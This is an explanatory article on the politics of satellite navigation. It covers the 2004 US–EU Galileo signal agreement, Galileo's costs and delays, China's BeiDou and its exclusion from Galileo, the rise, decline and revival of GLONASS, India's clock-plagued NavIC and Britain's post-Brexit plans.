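In November 2003 the EU agreed in principle to give up the overlay. According to Lewis, the United States in return accepted Galileo as an independent system and agreed to use the European structure for public signals, BOC(1,1), on future GPS satellites. This structure puts the signals' power about 1 MHz either side of the centre frequency, well away from the M-code's peaks. Sharing it also makes receivers that use both systems cheaper to build. The EU promised not to discriminate against American manufacturers, who had feared that the EU would make Galileo receivers compulsory or withhold the information needed to build them.

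Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, and Chris Patten, the EU's external relations commissioner, signed the agreement on 26 June 2004. *Inside Galileo*, the instalment of Hein's recollections in Inside GNSS that covers the talks, says that each side accepted a 0.1-decibel limit on interference, which means that one system may weaken the other's signal relative to the noise by only about 2 per cent. Beidleman, as well as Lindström and Gasparini, writing during the negotiations, put the overlap between the PRS and the M-code at the centre of the security dispute, as did Wolfowitz's letter. Hein instead remembers the central quarrel as one about a BOC(15,2.5) component of Galileo's public service.

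The settlement has lasted. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. GPS/GNSS International Activities Update* (2026) still listed compatibility and interoperability with foreign systems among the aims of American policy. With Galileo in place, Washington could no longer leave Europe without satellite navigation by degrading or withdrawing GPS. But under the settlement, the United States kept the ability to jam Galileo in a war zone, including its encrypted signal, without losing its own signal.

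### Cost and delay

Early estimates made Galileo look cheap. Commission officials liked to say that developing it would cost about as much as 100 km of high-speed railway. Later figures cover different periods and activities, so comparing them requires some care.

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Design and deployment to 2008 | €3.25 billion |
| 2001 | Investment and operation to 2020 | €7 billion |
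| 2003 | Deployment | €3.2–3.6 billion |
| 2007 | EU money to replace private finance | €3.4 billion |
| 2010 | Total over 20 years, as estimated by the think tank Open Europe | €22.2 billion |
| About 2012 | Commission's proposal for deployment and operation, 2014 to 2021 | €7 billion |

The last two EU figures alone add up to €10.4 billion, more than three times the original estimate for design and deployment, though they also cover some years of operation. Open Europe's total is about three times the 2001 figure, which also covered roughly two decades. Braibanti's prediction that the cost would at least double was, if anything, too low.

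Under the original plan, the EU and ESA would pay about €1.1 billion for development, and private companies would pay about two-thirds of the cost of deployment and recover it by charging for special services. Quarrels over national shares began almost at once. In December 2002 Germany and Spain rejected a compromise that the other 13 members of ESA were ready to accept. The companies and their governments then spent years arguing over contracts before forming a single consortium.

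Meanwhile free GPS spread to millions of cars, computers and phones. In 2007 the private investors concluded they could not make money against a free competitor and withdrew. The Commission took €3.4 billion from other programmes and paid for the satellites itself.

The EU went ahead with Galileo in 2007 even though the commercial case had collapsed. This is the best evidence of which motives mattered most, because a project pursued mainly as a business would have had reason to stop then. It suggests that independence, jobs and prestige were worth the money to EU governments, though by then they also had contracts and reputations to protect.

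Europe also benefited from its spending on Galileo before the system worked. In September 2000 the United States decided to add new signals to 12 GPS satellites it had already planned, bringing GPS modernisation forward by about eight years. Beidleman counts this decision among American efforts to make Galileo unnecessary. An American colleague later told Hein that Galileo was the best investment anyone had made in GPS.

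Galileo opened its public service in 2016, eight years later than first planned, 14 years after it was approved and 17 years after the Commission proposed it. It now reaches billions of smartphone users, according to ESA's *Three ways R&D has shaped Galileo Second Generation* (2026), and every smartphone sold in the EU's single market can receive it. ESA describes it as the most precise satellite navigation system in the world. Around 2012, the plan was for 30 satellites to provide an accuracy of four metres, and Galileo has since added a free high-accuracy service. Two more satellites were launched in December 2025. In the coming years, ESA expects to launch a second generation of satellites that can exchange data and measure the distances between themselves.

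The PRS has taken the longest. *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* (Wall, 2025) reported that Europe would miss its target of declaring the service operational by the end of 2025 and now expected to do so in 2026. The satellites and ground stations were ready, but some paperwork was not. More than 23 years after approval, European governments were still waiting for the formal start of the service designed for their use in a crisis.

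### Whose rockets

Europe built its own satellites but relied on Russian rockets to launch the first six. It would have lost its claim to Galileo's frequencies in 2006 if no satellite had used them by then. A Russian rocket launched the first test satellite, GIOVE-A, from Baikonur in Kazakhstan on 28 December 2005, and it began transmitting two weeks later. Russian Soyuz rockets also launched the second test satellite in 2008 and, from Europe's own spaceport in French Guiana, the first four satellites of the constellation in 2011 and 2012.

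Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the Soyuz flights from French Guiana, and Europe's new rocket, Ariane 6, was running late. In 2024 the EU therefore launched four Galileo satellites from Florida on two American Falcon 9 rockets. With Russia now an adversary, the EU relied on the country whose monopoly Galileo was meant to end. The December 2025 launch used an Ariane 6.

Depending on a foreign rocket is less dangerous than depending on a foreign signal. A state that refuses to launch a satellite can delay the system or stop its owner from replacing old satellites, but it cannot switch off the ones in orbit. Galileo's designers expected each satellite to last about ten years, so a refusal would reduce coverage gradually and leave Europe time to find another rocket. European companies supply the clocks that the signal depends on. Europe can therefore run Galileo from day to day without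 foreign permission, but it needs its own reliable rocket to stay independent for decades.

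## BeiDou and China's brief share in Galileo

China had more reason than Europe to expect a cutoff. In a war with the United States over Taiwan, American forces would want to deny it GPS. China's armed forces were already worried about relying on a foreign system in the 1980s, years before the two incidents that Chinese writers often name as the origin of BeiDou. From 2003 China was also a junior partner in Galileo, until the Europeans excluded it. That episode is the closest example in satellite navigation of offering a rival partial access.

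### How the programme began

In the 1980s the Chinese engineer Chen Fangyun proposed a way to locate users with only two satellites. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have regarded dependence on foreign navigation as a strategic weakness since at least the mid-1980s, according to *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023) explain in *China's BeiDou* that pictures of American precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened this view. A dispute over a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, followed in 1993, and work on BeiDou began in 1994. The PLA fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, and China launched the first BeiDou satellite on 31 October 2000.

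The 1994 date is credible because Wilson counts Chinese spending from that year, and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, also dates the start of work to then. A note in Wilson's paper defines its starting dates as the years of first launches, but that cannot be right for BeiDou, whose first launch came six years later.

China's BeiDou programme was already under way by the time of the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996. *BeiDou*, an article by three American officers (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022), gives the popular but mistaken account that China decided to develop the system after the crisis. The crisis may still have persuaded China to extend the system beyond its own region. The first BeiDou served only China, and the retired officer who made the missile story public spoke of a decision to build a global system.

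Chen's scheme worked differently from GPS. A control centre on the ground sent a signal through one satellite to the user's terminal, the terminal replied through both satellites, and the centre timed the replies. Let D₁ and D₂ be the known distances from the centre to the two satellites, and r₁ and r₂ the unknown distances from the satellites to the user. Leaving aside fixed delays in the equipment, the replies arrive after

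T₁ = 2(D₁ + r₁)/c and T₂ = (D₁ + r₁ + r₂ + D₂)/c

The centre calculates the distance r₁ from T₁, and then the distance r₂ from T₂. Each distance places the user on a sphere around one of the satellites. To find where the user is on the circle where the two spheres meet, the centre uses the user's height above sea level, which it can look up on a terrain map. It then sends the position back to the user.

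Only the centre's clock matters in this calculation, because every signal starts and ends there. The satellites relay signals and don't need precise clocks, which made the system easier for a newcomer to build. But users have to transmit, so the operator knows where they are and an enemy might find out. Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writing in 2004, found that the system was not accurate enough for most conventional military users. To guide missiles with its own satellites, China would need a system like GPS, with atomic clocks in orbit and receivers that don't transmit.

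### Whether the United States cut GPS in 1993 and 1996

The United States suspected the Yinhe, a container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors found none. In *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival* (South China Morning Post), Frank Chen states as fact that the United States jammed the ship's GPS and left it stranded in international waters. He links the humiliation to the start of work on BeiDou a year later.

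The operator of GPS cannot cut off a single ship, so someone would have had to jam the signal from nearby, which a warship or an aircraft could have done. But jamming does not explain why the Yinhe was stuck. Ships can cross oceans without GPS, and this one was held up by a dispute over its cargo. The United States had also not yet declared GPS fully operational, so the crew could have mistaken an ordinary gap in coverage for interference. None of this disproves the claim of deliberate interference, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

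The story about 1996 has a clearer source. That year, during a crisis over Taiwan, the PLA fired three missiles into the sea about 18.5 km from the Taiwanese port of Keelung. In November 2009 an unnamed retired officer told the South China Morning Post that the first missile had hit its target and that the PLA had then lost track of the other two (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). In Wilson's fuller version, the officer says the PLA "concluded" that an unexpected disruption to GPS was to blame. The officer called this an unforgettable humiliation and said it led China to decide to build a global system, whatever the cost.

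So the evidence is one man's recollection, 13 years later, of what the PLA had inferred. Sewall and colleagues call the disruption "alleged", but Millner and colleagues have since reported it as fact. Goward (2023), in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, says that China accused the United States of altering or denying the signals that guided the missiles. Goward heads an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, and he used the story to argue for one. The story was also useful to the retired officer, because China was spending billions of yuan on BeiDou when he told it.

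The American government denies having switched GPS off at any time since 1995. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* points out that millions of people around the world have recorded the signal continuously, so any interruption of the civilian service by its operators would have left obvious and widespread evidence. This is a strong argument against a switch-off in 1996, but a weaker one against local jamming, which only receivers near Taiwan would have noticed. The denial does not cover the Yinhe incident, which happened before 1995.

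There are also technical reasons to doubt a deliberate cutoff in 1996. RAND estimated that GPS would improve a Scud's accuracy by a quarter at most, which implies that missiles of this kind can do most of their steering without it. A missile that lost GPS should have landed further from its target, but not disappeared. The PLA might also have been using GPS only to track the missiles. A civilian receiver built to American export rules shuts down at a ballistic missile's speed and altitude, so a missile carrying one would have lost its position without any American interference, but this would not explain why the first missile succeeded. A deliberate cutoff looks unlikely, though local jamming remains possible.

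### Why the belief was enough

The PLA's beliefs about what had happened mattered more for Chinese policy than what had actually happened. When a receiver fails, its user may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault, a jammer or the provider. The United States knew whether it was responsible, but a denial could not settle the question because it would come from the suspect.

Even if the PLA was wrong about 1996, it could still be right to expect to lose GPS in a future war. The United States says openly that it will deny GPS to enemies by jamming it locally. Chinese planners could therefore point to stated American policy, while European governments were arguing about whether an ally might one day refuse them service.

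Building a system was cheap compared with what China stood to lose. According to Wilson, China reportedly spent $2.57 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion by 2020. The total, roughly $9 billion to $10.6 billion, is close to RAND's estimate for GPS. If Chinese leaders valued the harm from losing satellite navigation in a war at $500 billion, spending $10 billion to prevent it would have made sense as long as they put the chance of such a loss above 2 per cent, even without counting any benefit to industry. Proof that the United States had not disrupted GPS in 1996 would probably not have brought the PLA's estimate below 2 per cent.

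Wilson lists prestige and a domestic navigation industry alongside security as China's motives, but says the big effort to build the industry came after the United States stopped degrading the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability, in 2000 and the commercial potential became clear. If so, ending Selective Availability encouraged the commercial side of BeiDou, the opposite of what some American advisers had hoped.

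Access to a friendlier country's system did not stop China from building its own either. Russia agreed in 2000 to let China use GLONASS for navigation and weapons guidance, according to Millner and colleagues. Only seven GLONASS satellites were working by 2002, so the agreement was less useful than it sounds.

### What Europe offered

In September 2003 the European Commission announced that China would join Galileo. According to a press release in Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* (2005), China pledged €200 million, with €70 million for the development phase and the other €130 million to be invested through the private company that would deploy and run the system. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) gives the pledge as at least €230 million.

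The trade newspaper SpaceNews reported in 2006 that China would spend almost all of the €200 million (about $270 million) at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on building its own navigation industry. China paid a cash deposit of €5 million for a small ownership stake. The full €200 million would have been at most about 3 per cent of what China spent or planned to spend on BeiDou.

In October 2004, a Chinese government centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed Galileo's development. Three Chinese experts moved into its Brussels office in April 2005, and by June the two sides were preparing contracts for seven projects in China, covering satellites, ground equipment and applications. China was also to supply the search-and-rescue equipment for the first four satellites.

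The Commission wanted access to a huge market. Loyola de Palacio, its transport commissioner, said China would help Galileo become the world's main infrastructure for location services. China hoped to share in the revenue and weaken American dominance, and Matias thinks it also saw an excellent chance to acquire expertise and technology.

The partnership offered China a part in the work on Galileo, contact with European engineers and companies, and the prospect of some say in how the system was run. China was not paying to use the navigation signal, since Galileo had no satellites in orbit in 2003 and its public signal would be open to anyone once it did. The partnership is therefore a better test of whether letting a rival join a project slows the rival's own project than of whether offering it a good service does.

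### "Invited, and then uninvited"

The Europeans withheld the two things that would have given China some control. They reserved the PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal, for European authorities. They also planned to transfer ownership of Galileo in 2007 to a new Supervisory Authority, which would help oversee the PRS and would not admit outside governments. European transport ministers discussed China's role on 9 June 2006. "We cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority", one official told SpaceNews, adding that Europe still wanted a relationship with the Chinese.

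China's stake was due to lapse when the Joint Undertaking closed at the end of 2006, and officials expected to refund its deposit after deducting expenses. The rule was not aimed at China alone, since Israel had paid the same deposit and faced the same treatment. But American officials had objected to Chinese participation from the start. They feared that Galileo would help modernise the PLA and undercut the arms embargo Europe had imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Millner and colleagues count the end of China's involvement among Europe's concessions to Washington. In 2007 Galileo's private financing collapsed, along with the company through which China was supposed to invest the rest of its money.

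At a meeting in Brussels about five years later, someone asked Gongling Sun, the European representative of a Chinese state-owned space company, about the affair. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited", he replied, according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*. He shrugged and said that China had quietly carried on. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*, a commentary written after talks in December 2008, describes more resentment, saying the Chinese felt badly used and partly humiliated. It adds that China would have had less influence over Galileo than Japan and India had over GPS without paying the United States anything.

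China was already planning a global navigation system before Europe's rejection, so the rejection did not prompt the plan. In 2000 a Chinese government white paper made an independent navigation system a priority. In the spring of 2006, while still a partner in Galileo, China told European governments that it would expand BeiDou into a global constellation called Compass, later known as BeiDou-2. Rainer Grohe, who ran the Joint Undertaking, said the Chinese had assured him that this would not affect their role in Galileo, because Compass was military and Galileo was commercial. In November China announced that BeiDou would also have an open service, accurate to ten metres and possibly free, which made it a competitor for Galileo's customers.

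China knew by then that it would not get access to the PRS, and several European officials suspected that the Compass plan was a threat meant to win that access. It may have been partly that, but China launched the first satellite for the new constellation in April 2007 and kept launching more after there was nothing left to bargain for.

There is also little sign that the partnership slowed China down. China launched no navigation satellites between 2003 and 2007, possibly because it was waiting to see what Galileo would bring. But the gap also fits the time needed to design a new generation of satellites, and China was looking to buy their most important part before the partnership ended.

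### The Swiss clocks

Unlike the first BeiDou satellites, BeiDou-2 satellites had to carry atomic clocks. In June 2006 Pascal Rochet, head of the Swiss manufacturer Temex, told SpaceNews that China had ordered 18 to 20 rubidium clocks from his company, which was also making the clocks for Galileo. He thought China's order was for a constellation of 21 satellites, judging from the radiation levels the clocks would have to withstand.

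The rubidium clocks Temex sold to China were about three times less accurate than Galileo's, according to Rochet. They were similar to a model Temex had designed in the mid-1990s for a Russian scientific satellite. Galileo satellites also carry hydrogen masers, a still more accurate kind of atomic clock, which China did not get. ESA owned the maser technology because it had paid to develop it, so Temex could not export it without ESA's approval. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, approved the sale of the rubidium clocks because no international embargo covered them.

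The order of 20 clocks was too small for a whole constellation. At two rubidium clocks per satellite, as in Galileo's design, it would equip only ten satellites, so China would have to buy more or make its own. Rochet understood that about 80 Chinese scientists had been working on atomic clocks for five or six years and that their clocks still had deficiencies. He expected them to match Temex's rubidium clocks within another three or four years.

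### How much China learned from Europe

*In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe*, a Reuters report in the series *Inside China's military buildup* by Lague, Shiffman and Wilson (2013), argued that China gained a great deal from the Galileo partnership and that BeiDou's know-how came from it. The report drew on diplomatic cables, articles in technical journals and interviews with European researchers. It opens with engineers at Septentrio, a Belgian receiver maker, who tested BeiDou's signal at the end of 2012 and found it surprisingly accurate for a first attempt. Millner and colleagues also credit the partnership with providing BeiDou's technical foundations.

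The accuracy that surprised Septentrio shows that China had built a good system, but it does not show where China learned to build it. China had already been operating simpler navigation satellites for 12 years. If Rochet's account is right, Chinese work on atomic clocks began in 2000 or 2001, two or three years before the partnership. Galileo also had little experience of running a constellation that it could share. Its first test satellite flew in December 2005, only 16 months before the first BeiDou-2 satellite in the same kind of orbit.

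The clock sale is the best documented transfer, but it is hard to separate from ordinary trade. Temex sold its own design under Swiss export rules and could have done so even if China had never joined Galileo. The partnership may have given China valuable knowledge that is harder to trace. Working in Brussels may have helped the Chinese learn whom to approach and what to ask for, and Chinese companies presumably learned from their contracts for Galileo's ground equipment.

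If Chinese clocks were going to match the Swiss ones by 2009 or 2010, as Rochet forecast, the Swiss clocks saved China roughly three or four years at most. They probably saved less, because in March 2009 China still had ten launches planned for the following 20 months, and Chinese clocks might have been ready for many of those satellites. European help therefore seems to have brought BeiDou forward by a few years at most. When Europe made its offer, China already had the motive, the money, the rockets and a nine-year-old programme.

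More generous terms might not have changed the outcome. Even if the Europeans had given China the PRS, they would have kept the encryption keys, so the PLA would have depended on Brussels instead of Washington. If China had been given a vote in the Supervisory Authority, the other members could still have outvoted it. Chinese officials told their European counterparts that they saw Galileo as business and Compass as a strategic interest, and Europe's offer addressed only the business.

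### The signal on top of Europe's

China planned to put BeiDou's encrypted signal, which it calls the Authorised Service, on the frequencies that Europe had reserved for the PRS. Europe would then be unable to jam the Chinese signal without jamming its own. Europe had once proposed the same overlay on the American M-code, which would have created the same problem for the United States, but gave it up in the 2004 agreement.

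The plan also threatened Galileo's finances. The companies that still hoped to run the system needed about €600 million a year and expected about 20 per cent of their revenue, or some €120 million, to come from government use of the PRS. China was making that signal less attractive to armies and police forces.

Europe had no legal remedy, because both sides were using frequencies that international rules allowed them. In March 2009 the Chinese official Yin Jun told a Munich conference that two years of talks had produced "no concrete progress", partly because China's engineers were too busy building BeiDou to negotiate, SpaceNews reported. The Europeans asked the United States to press China, and it refused. According to The Space Review, some EU negotiators threatened to withdraw from the 2004 agreement. ESA's project manager said that later batches of Galileo satellites could carry a modified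 PRS if necessary, but moving the signal would probably have meant reopening that agreement. Around 2011 Commission officials were still calling the overlap a major problem for the EU's security. A year or so later an ESA official who handled relations with China said that nobody talked about it any more.

Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw the overlap as calculated revenge for Europe's treatment of China. But China had announced the plan in the spring of 2006, before its stake lapsed, and the overlap protected its military signal from European jamming regardless of how it felt about Galileo. Resentment may still have made China less willing to compromise. Hartwig Bischoff, a Commission official, acknowledged that the quarrel had reduced Chinese participation in EU research generally.

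### BeiDou in service

BeiDou-2 began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012, 18 years after the programme started. China had planned to reach global coverage by 2015, but it took until 2020, 26 years after the start. BeiDou-3, the third generation, began offering services worldwide in 2018, and China launched the constellation's last satellite in June 2020. For most of those 26 years, China's civilian users and much of its military could use GPS.

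In July 2026 China finished upgrading BeiDou's satellites in orbit. The system now has 50 working satellites, according to Xinhua's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System completes in-orbit upgrade* (2026), compared with 31 for GPS. These totals somewhat overstate BeiDou's advantage, because 15 of the 45 satellites it had in 2022 belonged to the second generation and served only Asia and the Pacific. Even so, Sewall and colleagues cite a count in which BeiDou satellites were visible more often than GPS satellites in 130 of 195 countries.

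According to Xinhua, BeiDou's public signal is accurate to better than 10 metres worldwide, and its time to within 20 nanoseconds, equivalent to about 6 metres of distance. These figures are upper limits, so typical errors should be smaller. A separate correction signal reduces the error to less than 0.3 metres horizontally and 0.6 metres vertically. Within China, ground stations allow positioning to the centimetre.

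BeiDou's use spread quickly after 2013, when Samsung and the American chipmaker Qualcomm brought out the first phones that could receive its signal. Its share of the Chinese market was close to 20 per cent in the middle of the decade, and by the end of 2019 more than 70 per cent of Chinese smartphones used it. The government helped. In 2020, for example, it reportedly urged carmakers to include BeiDou in their navigation systems within two years. By 2022 Chinese state media were claiming more than a billion users in over 200 countries and territories. Nearly all of these users' phones also use GPS.

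The latest figures are larger but harder to interpret. The Chinese map service Amap recorded one trillion BeiDou positioning requests on 22 February 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System drives economic growth and social development* (2026). Amap guided its users over 9 billion km that day, or about 110 requests per kilometre, so the trillion mostly reflects how often phones check their position. A more informative figure is the 450 million people who have activated BeiDou's short-message service, which lets a phone send texts by satellite. GPS has no equivalent. The service descends from Chen Fangyun's two-way design, which had seemed weak because it required users to transmit.

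The PLA has used BeiDou widely since at least 2014 and has built it into its ballistic and cruise missiles. This protects the PLA from American control of GPS, but not from jamming. After Al Jazeera reported that Iran was guiding missiles with an unjammable version of BeiDou, the navigation expert Todd Humphreys replied in March 2026 that the United States could do much to interfere with it, according to RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026).

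China now decides who else may use its encrypted signal. By the end of 2018 it had given one other country, Pakistan, access, and in 2019 it signed a memorandum with Saudi Arabia on military use of BeiDou. Sewall and colleagues warn that countries that build railways and power networks that rely on BeiDou may give Beijing leverage over them.

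## GLONASS, India's NavIC and Britain's cancelled system

Fear of depending on GPS contributed to Galileo and BeiDou, and both systems work. The Soviet Union did not use GPS when it decided to build GLONASS, although the Indian think tank CAPS (2021) lists it with the EU and China among the powers that built navigation satellites because the United States could degrade or deny GPS. India did depend on GPS, but its regional system, NavIC, could not provide positions for almost nine months of 2026. Britain lost its place in Galileo, planned its own system and cancelled it before building a satellite.

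### A Soviet counterpart to GPS

Soviet engineers conceived GLONASS in the late 1960s and completed its formal requirements in 1970, three years before the Pentagon created GPS. The government decided to develop the system in 1976. The Soviet navy already had navigation satellites, but they gave positions too slowly for aircraft and missiles. Soviet forces did not depend on GPS, which had no satellite in orbit until 1978. They wanted a capability that American forces were also about to get.

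The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1982, and Russia completed the constellation of 24 in 1995, 19 years after the decision to build it. Few people outside Russia used it, partly because of a difference in design. All GPS satellites broadcast on the same frequency, and the receiver tells them apart by their codes. GLONASS satellites shared a code and used different frequencies, given in the main civilian band by

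f = 1602 + 0.5625 n MHz

where n is a channel number, now between −7 and 6. A receiver for both systems therefore needed extra radio hardware, which most customers had no reason to pay for when GPS alone was good enough. Newer GLONASS satellites also broadcast signals of the GPS type.

### Collapse and recovery

To maintain a constellation, its owner has to replace satellites as they wear out. If there are N satellites and each lasts L years, it needs N/L new ones a year. The early GLONASS satellites had a design life of about three years, so Russia needed

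24 / 3 = 8 satellites a year

In the five years after December 1995, Russia launched six GLONASS satellites instead of about 40. Russia's economy had collapsed and the space budget had shrunk with it. By 2001 only a handful of the satellites were working, too few for reliable positioning.

From 2000, President Vladimir Putin's government made GLONASS a priority and doubled its funding. An improved satellite, GLONASS-M, first flew in 2003. Its seven-year design life cut the number of replacements to three or four a year. A failed launch in December 2010 destroyed three satellites that would have completed the constellation. Russia had 22 working satellites in early 2011 and reached 24 later that year.

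Fear of depending on GPS probably contributed to the revival of GLONASS. The United States had stopped degrading the public GPS signal in May 2000, and Russian civilians could use it for free, so restoring GLONASS would not have saved them money. But the United States had also announced that it could deny GPS over a region, and the Russian armed forces had to expect this in a war with NATO. Prestige and the hope of a domestic navigation industry were also reasons for the revival.

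The timing of GLONASS's revival depended heavily on money. Russia let the system decay in the 1990s and rebuilt it when rising oil revenue made this affordable. Dependence alone cannot explain the change, because Russia had as little control over GPS in 1997 as in 2003. But relations with Washington had worsened over the Kosovo war of 1999, so Russian leaders may have become more afraid of a cutoff as the state became richer. Rebuilding was also much easier than starting from nothing, because Russia had inherited a design, a ground network and internationally recognised frequencies.

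### Western electronics in Russian satellites

The next model, GLONASS-K, was designed to last ten years, so Russia would have needed only two or three new satellites a year. But it relied on imported radiation-resistant electronics. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU restricted exports of such parts. Russia launched its second GLONASS-K in November 2014 and did not launch a third until October 2020. GLONASS-K2, a heavier successor intended to use more Russian parts, first flew in August 2023, years late.

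Civilian and military users kept their service throughout. Russia finished making GLONASS-M satellites in 2015 but had enough in storage to keep launching them until November 2022, and many outlasted their design life. Russia had less need to launch new models while it still had old ones, so the long gap in GLONASS-K launches probably reflects both this stock and the shortage of parts. This makes the effect of the sanctions harder to measure.

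Western governments tightened the restrictions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia kept launching satellites. *Launch of a Glonass satellite* (Podvig, 2026), a post on a blog about Russia's strategic forces, records launches in August and on 18 September, and *Glonass satellite in orbit* (Podvig, 2026) records a third on 7 November. Those three satellites, launched in under three months, are more than Russia would need in an average year to replace satellites designed to last ten years. The launches don't show where the satellites' electronics came from, and some may still be foreign.

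In June 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the Russian space agency, said that GLONASS gave Russia "absolute sovereignty" in navigation (Forrester, 2026, *Russia claims “sovereignty” in satellite navigation*). That is fair as a description of who controls the signal, since no foreign government can switch GLONASS off, but foreign suppliers were able to delay its modernisation by years.

### What the United States refused India

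In the summer of 1999, India and Pakistan fought for 74 days in the mountains around Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In the usual account of NavIC's origins, the United States refused India's request for GPS data during the war, and India resolved to build its own system. Accounts differ on what the United States withheld. The think tank C3S says it was GPS data for the region. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* says the Americans "reportedly" denied vital satellite information. Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that foreign navigation access was restricted over the combat zone.

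Good evidence contradicts Business Today's version. *Airpower at 18,000’* (Lambeth, 2012), a study based partly on interviews with Indian commanders, reports that only one Indian squadron had GPS at the start of the war, so the air force bought hand-held receivers on the open market and fitted them in its aircraft. Pilots entered a target's coordinates and dropped their bombs at a calculated distance from it, which let them attack from above the reach of Pakistani shoulder-fired missiles. MiG-21 pilots also bombed at night using GPS receivers and stopwatches. The Pakistani air force's director of operations later described the same GPS-assisted bombing. These methods would not have worked if the United States had been jamming the signal over Kargil.

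India did not need American permission to use the public GPS signal, so if it did request "GPS data", it must have meant something else. Selective Availability, which made the public signal less accurate, was still on in 1999, and India might have asked for the keys to the more accurate military signal. It might also have wanted satellite images. C3S writes that the data would have revealed Pakistani troops and their movements, which images could do, whereas GPS locates only the person holding the receiver. The United States may well have refused either request, but doing so would not have cut off a service India was using.

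Even a refusal of this kind lacks official confirmation. The Indian defence analyst Ajey Lele said in January 2016 that no official information about a denial was publicly available, only a few media references (Lele 2016). Inside GNSS traces its account to a Times of India article of 5 April 2014, 15 years after the war and one day after India launched its second navigation satellite. The launch gave the newspaper an obvious reason to look for a dramatic beginning to the story.

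The Indian government approved the system in May 2006, seven years after Kargil. The delay casts some doubt on the refusal as the trigger, though officials may have needed the time to design a system and find the money. A warning from S. Ramakrishnan, the director of a major Indian space centre, is better evidence of the motive. C3S quotes him as saying that some countries can deny service during a conflict and use this to apply pressure. India could reasonably fear this whatever happened in 1999, just as China could fear losing GPS even if the story about its missiles was wrong. The project also had a civilian purpose. The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* describes its aim as an independent regional service to support social and economic growth.

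### A system on the edge of four satellites

India saved a lot of money by serving only its own region. NavIC needs seven satellites, in orbits about 36,000 km up that keep them over India and the surrounding area, while a global system in lower orbits needs at least 24. According to the Planetary Society, the government approved $210 million for NavIC in 2006, and the cost had risen to $527.9 million by 2014. The Space Review's *NavIC* reports that India's state auditor counted only about $375–380 million spent by March 2017, so the larger figure may be a budget India had not fully spent. Either amount is a small fraction of the roughly $10 billion that GPS had cost by 1995.

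India launched the first NavIC satellite on its own rocket in July 2013. The system was working from April 2018, with seven satellites providing positions, according to a parliamentary answer on the website of the national space agency, ISRO (2019). That was 12 years after approval.

By then its clocks were already failing. Each first-generation satellite carried three rubidium atomic clocks from SpectraTime, the renamed Swiss firm that had earlier sold clocks to China. One clock on the first satellite failed in July 2016, and the other two followed. By May 2018, nine of the 24 clocks India had put into orbit had failed. Satellites without a working clock were useless for navigation, but some could still broadcast short messages.

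Rockets and engines failed too. India lost a replacement satellite at launch in August 2017. In January 2025 it launched NVS-02, the second of an improved generation, but a command did not reach a valve in the satellite's engine, leaving it in the wrong orbit. By July 2025, only four of the 11 satellites launched were providing positions, according to a ministerial reply reported in The Week's *Only four of 11 NavIC satellites provide PNT services Jitendra Singh* (2025). Another four were broadcasting messages, two had missed their intended orbits, and India had retired one.

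Then, on 13 March 2026, the clock on a fourth satellite, IRNSS-1F, stopped, three days after the satellite reached the end of its ten-year design life. ISRO reported the failure in *IRNSS-1F successfully completed its mission life of 10 years* (2026). That left India with three satellites with working clocks, one fewer than a receiver needs to fix its position. NavIC could still provide the time, because a receiver at a known location needs only one satellite to work out its clock error.

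The government told parliament in July that the loss had not created a security problem. Receivers could combine NavIC with GPS, Galileo and GLONASS, and the armed forces did so, according to Business Today. Navigation continued, but for almost nine months India relied on foreign signals for the service NavIC was supposed to protect. The Space Review described a more serious risk than the government did, noting that Pakistan has access to BeiDou's military signal.

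India launched NVS-03 on 30 October and put it into service on 3 December, restoring NavIC's positioning service with four satellites, according to Prokerala's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026). The service would end again if one more satellite failed, and one of the four, launched in April 2014, is more than two years past its ten-year design life. India's space agency plans three more launches to complete the set of seven, according to ThePrint, but the minister who described them in August gave no dates.

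India has also developed its own rubidium clock, which first flew in 2023. This has reduced its dependence on foreign suppliers but not ended it. The third Indian clock to reach orbit is on NVS-03, which also carries imported clocks, and one of the first two is on the stranded NVS-02.

Use of NavIC has grown mainly where the government promotes or requires it. Since April 2019, commercial vehicles have had to carry tracking devices that can use the system. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said in November 2026 that more than 5 million vehicles had trackers, and that the agency's systems were following over 10,400 locomotives and around 64,000 fishing boats (The New Indian Express' *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service* (2026)). Some phone chips support NavIC, but few people have easy access to it, according to The Space Review, which attributes this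 to ISRO's neglect of receivers and ground equipment while the first satellites were going up. It also suggests that missions to the Moon and Mars may have drawn attention away from navigation.

### Britain's 28-month plan

Britain had a clearer grievance than India. Its companies had built important parts of Galileo, including the first test satellite and the navigation equipment for many later ones. In 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the EU, the European Commission began excluding British companies from security-sensitive contracts. Britain would also lose its role in designing and overseeing the PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. The EU was willing to discuss letting Britain use the PRS as an outsider, but the British government did not want its armed forces to rely on a signal whose security it could no longer check.

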